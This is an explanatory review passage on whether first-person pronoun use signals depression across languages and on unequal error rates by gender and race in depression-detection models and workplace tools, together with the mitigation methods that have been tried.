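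In this task, adolescents with higher depression scores did use more negative emotion words (r = 0.35, and between 0.31 and 0.36 at each clinic). *Detecting depression in speech using verbal behavior analysis* (Amorese, Cuciniello and colleagues, 2025) also found more negative emotion words among depressed speakers in a sample from Northern Ireland, Italy and Russia. Emotion words may therefore be easier to use as signals of depression across languages than pronouns, whose frequency depends heavily on grammar.

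*Linguistic markers for major depressive disorder* (Trifu, Nemeș and colleagues, 2024) compared the Romanian of 62 patients on medication for depression with that of 43 healthy people. "I" words made up a median of 5.2% of the patients' words and 5.6% of the healthy group's, not a significant difference. The researchers suggest that the software may have missed some first-person language in verb endings and the short forms of Romanian pronouns. They cite an earlier comparison in which "I" words averaged 1.2% of Romanian text and 2.8% of English text.

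This result has two other good explanations. First, the interviewer asked everyone to talk about something they enjoyed, such as a hobby, and Tuck and colleagues found no association in happy English narratives either. Second, the patients were much older, with a median age of 54 compared with 35 for the healthy group. If first-person singular use falls with age as it did among Rouhizadeh and colleagues' Facebook users, the age gap alone would lower the patients' average by more than a third of a standard deviation, while the expected increase from depression is only about a quarter. Trifu and colleagues did not adjust for age because it was too closely related to education in their sample.

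The finding for "we" is also easy to misread, because the abstract says that patients mostly used the plural form, but in the results table patients used "we" less often (0.14%) than healthy people did (0.54%).

### Chinese and Korean

In *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis*, Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2023) compared one month of posts by 789 users of the social media platform Weibo with the users' scores on a 20-item depression questionnaire. "Wǒ" ("I") contributed little to their predictions. They suggest that one reason is that Chinese verbs do not change with the person, so when a speaker leaves out "wǒ", there is no verb ending to count instead. If depressed people leave out the subject more often than others, as an earlier study they cite suggests, counting pronouns would underestimate self-reference most in the people it is meant to identify.

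Lyu and colleagues also point out that Chinese speakers sometimes say "I" to take the listener's point of view and express closeness. A higher count of "I" would then partly reflect attention to the listener.

In the Weibo study, however, the use of "I" was significantly correlated with depression scores until the researchers corrected for testing 117 features. In a sample of this size, a correlation has to reach about 0.07 to be significant before the correction and about 0.13 after it. The correlation for "I" must have been between the two. The six-lab study's 0.10 is also in that range, so it would not have been significant after the correction either. If the Weibo correlation was positive (the paper shows its direction only in a chart), it was about as strong as the usual finding.

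The best model used 20 features and predicted depression scores with a correlation of 0.33. None of the features was "I", though some may have provided the same information.

In the clearest positive result in Chinese, Wang and colleagues found that students with depressive symptoms used more first-person singular pronouns when describing sad memories. The difference was large (d of about 0.7), but the study was small and left out people with scores near the cut-off. *The Expressions of Depression and Anxiety in Chinese Psycho-counseling* reports no such relation among counselling clients, and Yeh and colleagues found no clear difference in any of their three Chinese datasets. These studies suggest that the association can appear in Chinese, perhaps mainly when people describe something sad, but is unreliable.

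The Korean evidence is harder to interpret because the researchers counted words in English translations. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* analyzed 304 interviews recorded with 92 patients over a year. Speech-recognition software transcribed the interviews, a translation program translated them into English, and the English version of LIWC counted the words. First-person singular use was not significantly associated with the severity of depression, but fourteen other features were, most strongly words about death.

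The researchers suggest that Korean speakers' habit of leaving out "I" may explain the missing association. But English usually requires a subject, so the translation program would have had to add one to many of these sentences. For example, it might translate "jami an wayo", literally "sleep doesn't come", as "I can't sleep". The count therefore depends partly on how accurately the program supplied the missing subjects, and nobody checked the translations by hand. All the patients also had bipolar disorder, so the result may not apply to people with depression alone.

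Human coders could mark who each sentence is about, even when the speaker uses no pronoun. The Turkish researchers recommend checking automatic counts against this kind of coding. A stronger test would be to ask bilingual people to describe the same sad event in both languages, because the grammar would change while each person's depression and subject matter stayed the same.

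## Unequal errors between groups and attempts to reduce them

A model that relies on "I" should make unequal errors when groups differ in how often they use the word or in how strongly its use is correlated with depression. Most studies that compared depression models' errors across groups found them unequal. However, the group that fares worst varies by dataset, and no study has isolated how much pronouns contribute.

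### Two sets of Twitter users

*Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze, 2021) trained classifiers on two datasets of Twitter users. CLPsych contains 475 users who had announced a diagnosis of depression and 475 others, and Multitask contains 1,400 of each. In both datasets, the comparison users were matched to the depressed users by estimated age and gender.

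Nobody had asked these users about their gender or race, so the researchers estimated both from the words in the tweets, using programs that were right 82% to 83% of the time in tests. To reduce mistakes, they kept only users for whom the programs' confidence was above 95%. This favours people whose writing matches the patterns the programs use to identify their group, so the results reflect writing style as much as demographic group. For some CLPsych users, the researchers could estimate gender and race from names instead, and predictions still tended to be worse for people of colour.

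There were too few Black, Asian and Hispanic users to analyse separately, so the researchers combined them as "people of colour". The CLPsych training data contained no Hispanic men. The researchers used a logistic regression classifier with word counts, LIWC categories, topics and word embeddings as features, and they removed pronouns from the stop list. The table gives the classifier's F1 for each group. The last column shows results from models trained on equal numbers of users from each of the four groups.

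| Group | CLPsych | Multitask | Multitask, equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Women of colour | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| White men | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Men of colour | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

Women of colour have the lowest F1 in CLPsych but the highest in Multitask, where men of colour have the lowest. The two datasets were collected in almost the same way, so it is hard to think of anything about depression that would cause this reversal. Small samples are a more likely reason. The published margins of error are narrow (0.41 ± 0.013), but they appear to describe the average over 100 retrained models, and retraining doesn't make up for having few people to test on.

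The study also found that depressed users generally used first-person pronouns more than comparison users did, but there was no clear difference among people of colour in CLPsych or among men of colour in Multitask. In Multitask, predictions were also worst for men of colour. CLPsych fits this pattern less well, because men of colour showed no clear difference there either and their F1 was 0.76.

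The pronoun measure is also a poor test of "I" because it merged LIWC's categories for "I" and "we" and counted the share of tweets with at least one such word. If depression raised a person's use of "I" from 5.0% to 5.5% of words and lowered "we" from 1.0% to 0.5%, the total would stay at 6.0%, and the merged measure could miss the change in "I". Rai and colleagues found changes in these directions on Facebook.

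Having fewer training examples does not fully explain the gaps. When the researchers trained models on equal numbers of users from each group, errors were still more common for people of colour. Predictions for these groups kept improving as the researchers added users from other groups, so some signs of depression carry over between groups.

### Gender gaps that point in different directions

If women's higher baseline use of "I" were the main cause of unequal errors, models would flag women more often than men, both correctly and incorrectly. Sherman, Harrigian and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Gender*, found a similar pattern on Reddit. They used gender labels people attached to their own posts in r/AskMen and r/AskWomen, and counted anyone who had posted in r/depression as depressed. They then removed the r/depression posts and trained separate models on men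 and women.

Both models scored higher on men than on women, one by 0.770 to 0.702 and the other by 0.758 to 0.707. The models seemed to flag too many women. Training a separate model for each gender did not solve the problem, because results for women were almost the same whichever gender's posts a model was trained on. The test sets contained only around 300 men and 265 women, so part of the gap could be due to chance.

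"I", "me" and "my" raised the estimate of depression in both models, but some phrases containing "my" had opposite effects for men and women. "My mum" was a sign of depression in men and of its absence in women, while "my son" was the reverse. Sherman and colleagues suspect that a few features of this kind cause the gap, but they did not remove any to test this.

Other models miss depression in women. *Depression diagnosis from patient interviews using multimodal machine learning* reports that its model performed worse for female patients, particularly at identifying those who were depressed. Women's higher baseline use of "I" would push a model toward over-diagnosing them, but this result means developers cannot assume that it does.

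### Clinical interviews and large language models

Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025), in *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, compared Mental-RoBERTa with GPT-4o-mini on DAIC-WOZ, the interviews conducted by the animated character Ellie. Mental-RoBERTa is a relative of BERT trained on text about mental health, and they fine-tuned it on the interviews. They gave GPT-4o-mini one, three or five labelled interviews as examples before asking about a new one.

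Their fairness score compares only true positive rates, although they call it equalised odds. The false positive rates follow from the balanced accuracy they report, which is the average of the true positive rate and specificity:

false positive rate = 1 + true positive rate − 2 × balanced accuracy

Before any correction, Mental-RoBERTa identified 53% of depressed women and 39% of depressed men, and wrongly flagged about 8% of women and 5% of men who were not depressed. Both rates were higher for women, as we would expect if women use "I" more than men regardless of depression. But only 23 women and 19 men in the data were depressed, so the 14-point gap in detection could easily be due to chance.

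GPT-4o-mini behaved differently. The table shows its results with three prompts. The plain prompt asked only for a judgement. The second listed signs of depression, starting with first-person singular pronouns, then negative emotion words, repetition, abstract style and certain verb tenses. The third added an instruction to treat people equally regardless of gender, race and other characteristics.

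| Prompt | Depressed men found | Other men flagged | Depressed women found | Other women flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One example, plain | 74% | 36% | 81% | 23% |
| One example, signs listed | 80% | 40% | 85% | 29% |
| One example, signs and fairness instruction | 78% | 38% | 81% | 27% |
| Five examples, plain | 77% | 39% | 79% | 25% |
| Five examples, signs listed | 87% | 61% | 92% | 54% |

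With every prompt, GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged more men than women. It was evidently not just counting pronouns, because that would have led to more false alarms among women. The score that Junias and colleagues used does not reflect this gap. It rises from 0.93 to 0.97 (1 means equal) between the first and third rows, while the gap in false positive rates barely changes.

Listing the signs in the prompt made the model flag more people without making it better at telling who was depressed. With five examples, false alarms among women more than doubled. Nearly everyone says "I" in an interview about themselves, so telling a model to look for first-person pronouns may not add the expert knowledge the prompt's writer intended. The prompt named several signs at once, so the experiment cannot show how much of the increase came from the pronouns.

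The results by race rest on few depressed participants: 3 Hispanic, 9 African American and 21 White. GPT-4o-mini did best for African American participants, with a balanced accuracy of 0.84 when given one example, compared with 0.69 for Hispanic and 0.66 for White participants. But on Facebook, Rai and colleagues' models did much worse for Black users. This difference between interviews and public posts may be real, but nine depressed African American participants are too few to establish it.

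In a larger study, *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026) gave five newer language models transcripts of interviews with 555 adults about stressful experiences. Trained clinicians had diagnosed the participants in separate interviews, and 81 had major depression. All five models were less accurate for women. GPT-5 Mini was right for 87% of men and 82% of women, GPT-4.1 Mini for 91% and 82%, and LLaMA 3 for 89% and 72%.

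Accuracy can differ between groups even when a model treats them identically. A program that never flagged anyone as depressed would be right for 85% of this sample, which is better than four of the five models. If 19% of the women and 10% of the men were depressed, the same program would be right for 81% of women and 90% of men, almost exactly GPT-4.1 Mini's result. LLaMA 3's gap of 17 percentage points is harder to explain this way. We would need the false negative and false positive rates for each sex to know whether the models miss depressed women or wrongly flag healthy ones.

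Zhu and colleagues found no consistent disadvantage for non-White participants across the four diagnoses they tested. For depression alone, however, all five models were less accurate for non-White participants, by 3 to 8 percentage points. The five results are not independent because the models were tested on the same people, and only about a fifth of the sample was non-White. The models are also small or older, so these figures may not apply to the strongest models available in late 2026.

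### Deleting pronouns

The simplest remedy is to put "I", "me" and "my" back on the stop list. This removes from the model's input both the gender difference in the use of these words and any information they carry about depression, although other words may still carry some of each.

No study described here trained the same model with and without pronouns and compared its errors by group. The nearest comparison, on the CLPsych data, is between a model that used only LIWC categories and one that used only word counts. The LIWC model had slightly more equal errors, with an average difference between groups of 0.17 instead of 0.20. But its F1 for White women was much lower (0.68 instead of 0.77), while its F1 for women of colour was only slightly higher (0.45 instead of 0.42). Both models had access to pronouns, so this comparison is better evidence of the tradeoff between accuracy and equality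 than of the effect of deleting pronouns.

Aguirre and Dredze (2021), in *Qualitative Analysis of Depression Models by Demographics*, looked for topics common among misclassified users in the same two datasets. They deleted all stop words and pronouns before fitting a topic model, and acknowledged that this could erase signs of depression. For each topic, they calculated the share of its use that came from users whom a depression classifier had misclassified.

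Several of the topics with the highest error rates had little to do with mental health. Among men of colour in Multitask, misclassified users accounted for 95% of the use of a topic about the boy band One Direction, compared with 9% among White women. In CLPsych, a topic of words common in African American English had an error rate of 58% among women of colour and 25% among White women. The researchers suggest that the training data contained too few examples of this way of writing, so the classifier gave it too much weight.

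The data include so few men of colour that a handful of One Direction fans could produce the first result. Aguirre and Dredze also deleted pronouns only for the topic analysis, and apparently not from the depression classifiers, so their study does not show how deletion changes errors. But it found that text without pronouns still contains many words linked both to a group and to a model's mistakes, and a classifier can use those words as proxies.

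### Balancing the training data

Researchers can also balance the number of people from each group in the training data. If White women make up most of the data, the model can do well overall by learning how White women express depression. This no longer works when the groups are equal in size, but researchers usually equalize them by discarding data from the larger groups.

In Multitask, making the groups equal raised F1 for men of colour only from 0.45 to 0.48, which is within the margin of error, and lowered F1 for White women by 0.15. The gap narrowed mainly because the model got worse for everyone else. The equalised odds measure, where 0 means equal, went only from 0.13 to 0.12, though Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze describe the improvement in fairness as considerable. A milder adjustment, matching the groups' shares to national estimates of who is depressed, helped men of colour more.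 Their F1 rose to about 0.55, while F1 for White women was still 0.75.

Balancing a training set can mean discarding most of the data. In *Exploring biases related to the use of large language models*, Perez-Toro, Dineley and colleagues (2025) studied transcripts of people in England, Spain and the Netherlands talking about something they looked forward to. More than three quarters of the 2,890 English recordings came from women. To balance severity, age and gender and keep every comparison the same size, the researchers cut each training set to 208 recordings, about 7% of the English total. Age affected the models more consistently than gender, which affected only some of them, so balancing gender alone could leave the larger problem in place.

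Like matching, balancing can keep a model from using gender as a shortcut, but it can't remove the difference in how often women and men say "I". It also can't create a link between "I" and depression in a group that lacks one.

### Thresholds and norms for each group

If the problem is a level difference, developers can correct for it. In the invented example, a threshold of 7.0% for men and 7.5% for women gives both groups the same true and false positive rates. Comparing each person with the average for their own group has the same effect. Some psychological tests use norms this way, so a score shows how unusual a person is among people like them.

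The program then has to know each person's group. People may not want to tell a screening program this, and some belong to no listed group or to several. The program could infer gender from the text, but imperfectly. Suppose a gender classifier is right 83% of the time, like the one in the Twitter study, and its mistakes are unrelated to how often people say "I". The example program would then wrongly flag 17.0% of women and 15.0% of men, down from 22.7% and 15.9%. In reality the mistakes would not be random, because the classifier would tend to classify women who write like typical men as men.

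Setting separate norms for each group also requires enough people in each group. If first-person singular use has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the average for 25 people has a standard error of 0.4 points, almost as large as the half-point gender gap the norm is meant to correct. Three genders, five age bands and five racial groups make 75 combinations, and many of them would have fewer than 25 people in most of the datasets described here.

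A flag can mean different things in different groups even when error rates are equal. If separate thresholds equalised the error rates for women and men, flagged women would still be depressed more often than flagged men, because depression is more common among women. *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records*, a study of clinical notes, describes the same conflict in its own data: a correction based on equalised odds can create differences in precision when the condition is more common in one group than another. A doctor who followed up every flag would find that a larger share of the flagged men were false alarms.

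### Training models to make equal errors

Developers can also build fairness into training. A model normally learns by reducing its average loss, a measure of how far its predicted probabilities are from the labels. Small groups have little influence on that average. Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.5 on a group of 100 people and 0.9 on a group of 10. Reducing the small group's loss by 0.2 would improve the overall average only as much as reducing the large group's by 0.02.

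Worst-group loss replaces the average loss over everyone with the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. In this example, the model could reduce that loss only by doing better for the 10 people. Junias and colleagues tried this with Mental-RoBERTa, along with a milder-looking alternative that keeps the usual loss and adds a penalty proportional to the largest gap between groups. Each cell in the table gives the share of depressed participants the model found, followed by the share of other participants it wrongly flagged.

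| Training | African American | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46% / 4% | 0% / 0% | 71% / 20% |
| Worst-group loss | 74% / 29% | 88% / 31% | 63% / 33% |
| Penalty on gaps | 98% / 85% | 100% / 84% | 98% / 84% |

Ordinary training produced a model that never flagged a Hispanic participant. Training with worst-group loss made both kinds of error much more even across groups, but it raised false alarms in every group. Among White participants, it also detected fewer of those who were depressed, and balanced accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.65. Junias and colleagues conclude that the method improved fairness without substantially reducing accuracy, which seems too generous for White participants. The 88% figure for Hispanic participants is an average over repeated runs on the same three depressed people.

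Penalising the model for gaps in error rates between groups almost closed those gaps, because the model flagged nearly everyone. It scored 0.98 or more for fairness but would be useless for screening. Any program that gives everyone the same answer satisfies equalised odds perfectly, so fairness measures mean little unless researchers also report accuracy.

Chiang, Brennan and colleagues (2026) ran into the same difficulty in *FAIR_XAI*. When they penalised a model during training for relying on features closely related to gender, it predicted the same class for everyone. They also instructed two small models to ignore gender and race, apply consistent standards and correct themselves if they noticed an assumption about a group. For one of them, Qwen2-VL, this made the true positive rates equal, but accuracy on a set of clinical interviews fell severely from an already low 34%. The prompts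 stated each participant's gender and race and then told the model to disregard them, so leaving them out would have been a simpler first step.

### Removing group information from representations

Researchers can also try to remove group information from a neural model's representation of a text. In adversarial training, a second classifier (the adversary) learns to predict the writer's gender from the representation. The main model learns to predict depression while making the adversary's predictions less accurate. If the adversary does no better than chance, the depression prediction should not be able to depend on gender.

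Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found that demographic information remained in a model's representations even after the adversary's accuracy fell to chance during training. A new classifier trained on the finished representations recovered the writers' demographic attributes with accuracy well above chance, and this held across several tasks, attributes and datasets. The main model had apparently learned only to defeat the particular adversary it was trained against.

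Later researchers have tried to improve the method. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) theoretically guarantees that its version does not leak demographic information once training has converged. It also uses a stricter test, which measures how compactly a classifier can describe the group labels given the representations. Its example task is detecting hate speech, where the writer's state of mind matters less than in detecting depression.

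Pronouns show why it is hard to remove gender information from a model that detects depression. Women and men say "I" at different rates, so a representation with no information about gender cannot contain the raw rate of "I". At best, the model could use other words to estimate how often a writer would be expected to say "I" and keep only the excess. This would be like comparing each writer with the norm for their gender, but without a gender label. A cruder model would drop the pronoun altogether and lose its information about depression.

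In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) worked with audio recordings. They trained one part of their model to predict depression from gender alone and another to predict it from gender and voice together. For each new person, they subtract the gender-only prediction from the combined one. They report that this reduced the gender gap and improved detection. However, their test set had only 7 depressed women and 7 depressed men, so one more correct detection raises a group's true positive rate by 14 percentage points. The method also removes only the direct effect of gender on the prediction. It would not correct for men and women using a word such as "I" at different rates, and nobody seems to have tried it on pronouns.

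### What missed cases and false alarms cost

If a program misses a depressed person, that person may get treatment late or not at all. This matters most for people who already receive less care. Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze cite research showing that Black and Hispanic Americans are less likely than White Americans to be treated for depression, and a program that misses them more often would widen the gap. A false alarm takes up a clinician's time and may worry the patient. If the result reaches an employer or an insurer, it can also lead them to suspect a healthy person of being depressed.

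A voice-screening tool identified about 71% of people with moderate to severe depression and ruled it out in about 74% of those without, according to Healio's *AI-based biomarker tool may serve as a promising aid for depression screening* (2025). The press release *AI-based tool uses speech patterns to detect moderate to severe depression* (2025) adds that the study analysed over 14,000 voice samples from the United States and Canada. Medical Economics' *Can AI detect depression based on the way a patient talks* reports that the tool could run in the background of a doctor's visit and is meant to assist clinicians. The tool probably does not count pronouns, because it works on speech patterns and is called a "voice biomarker", a term that usually refers to sound.

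Among 1,000 patients, 80 of them depressed, a tool with these error rates would find 57 and miss 23. It would also wrongly flag 239 others, so about one flagged patient in five would be depressed. Suppose everyone flagged then fills in the PHQ-9, which has the error rates Kroenke and colleagues found and makes errors independent of the tool's. False alarms would drop from 239 to about 30, and the questionnaire would still identify 50 of the 57 depressed patients. It cannot identify the 23 the tool missed, because they never fill it in. In a two-step process like this, too many false alarms take up some of a group's time, but too many missed cases leave its depressed members without access to care.

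How to weigh missed cases against false alarms is a matter of judgement, and the choice can conflict with equal treatment. If missing a depressed person is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best rule is to flag anyone whose probability of depression is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. With depression in 10.4% of women and 5.5% of men, a program that used only gender would flag every woman and no man. Adding a weak signal such as the use of "I" would change the decision for only some people. Equalised odds rules out such unequal error rates, but meeting it means missing more depressed women or raising more false alarms among men than the 9% rule would.

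Continuous monitoring increases the number of false alarms. A program that wrongly flags 5% of healthy people each week would flag 93% of them at least once in a year if its errors were independent from week to week. If the program relied on pronouns, its errors would not be independent, because some people consistently say "I" more than others. Fewer healthy people would be flagged during the year, but the same ones would be flagged repeatedly, and more of them would be women than men.

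### Systems that read pronouns

The best-documented commercial use of function words is at Receptiviti, a Toronto company that analyses workplace messages for employers. Quartz's *Work email holds clues to your mental health* reports that the company analyses emails, Slack messages and voice, and relies on words people use without thinking, such as pronouns and prepositions. Benefits Canada's *Using AI to gauge employee well-being, satisfaction* instead says the method focuses on what people say rather than how they say it. Quartz's account fits the product better, since the company builds on LIWC. Receptiviti's entry on Insight Platforms, a directory of research software, lists measures of depression, stress, anxiety and burnout.

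Receptiviti's own researchers also use pronouns as signs of distress. Ireland, Adams and Farrell (2022), in *Tracking Mental Health Risks and Coping Strategies in Healthcare Workers’ Online Conversations*, analysed 67 million words that 5,409 doctors and nurses wrote on Reddit, and treated more frequent use of "they" as part of a pattern of social withdrawal. These sources show that Receptiviti uses pronouns, but not how much weight its depression measure gives to "I".

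*How AI Helps Detect Depression and Anxiety Early* (2026), from the online therapy company Talkspace, says that AI tools for therapy support track the use of "I" and "me" along with negative language, and that shifts in how someone writes or speaks can indicate declining mental health. It does not say that Talkspace's own software does this, although Ren and colleagues tested pronoun features on messages from Talkspace clients. The article warns that AI can be less accurate for marginalised groups when the training data leaves them out. The slope difference on Facebook suggests that including these groups may not be enough.

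An app that looks for changes in word use compares people with their own past. This avoids the difference in baseline between women and men, but a change of subject or audience still affects the comparison.

People use "I" more when they write to someone of higher rank, so a program that scores workplace emails by pronoun use could rate junior staff as more distressed than their managers when both feel the same. It could also rate an employee as less distressed after a promotion when their mood hasn't changed.
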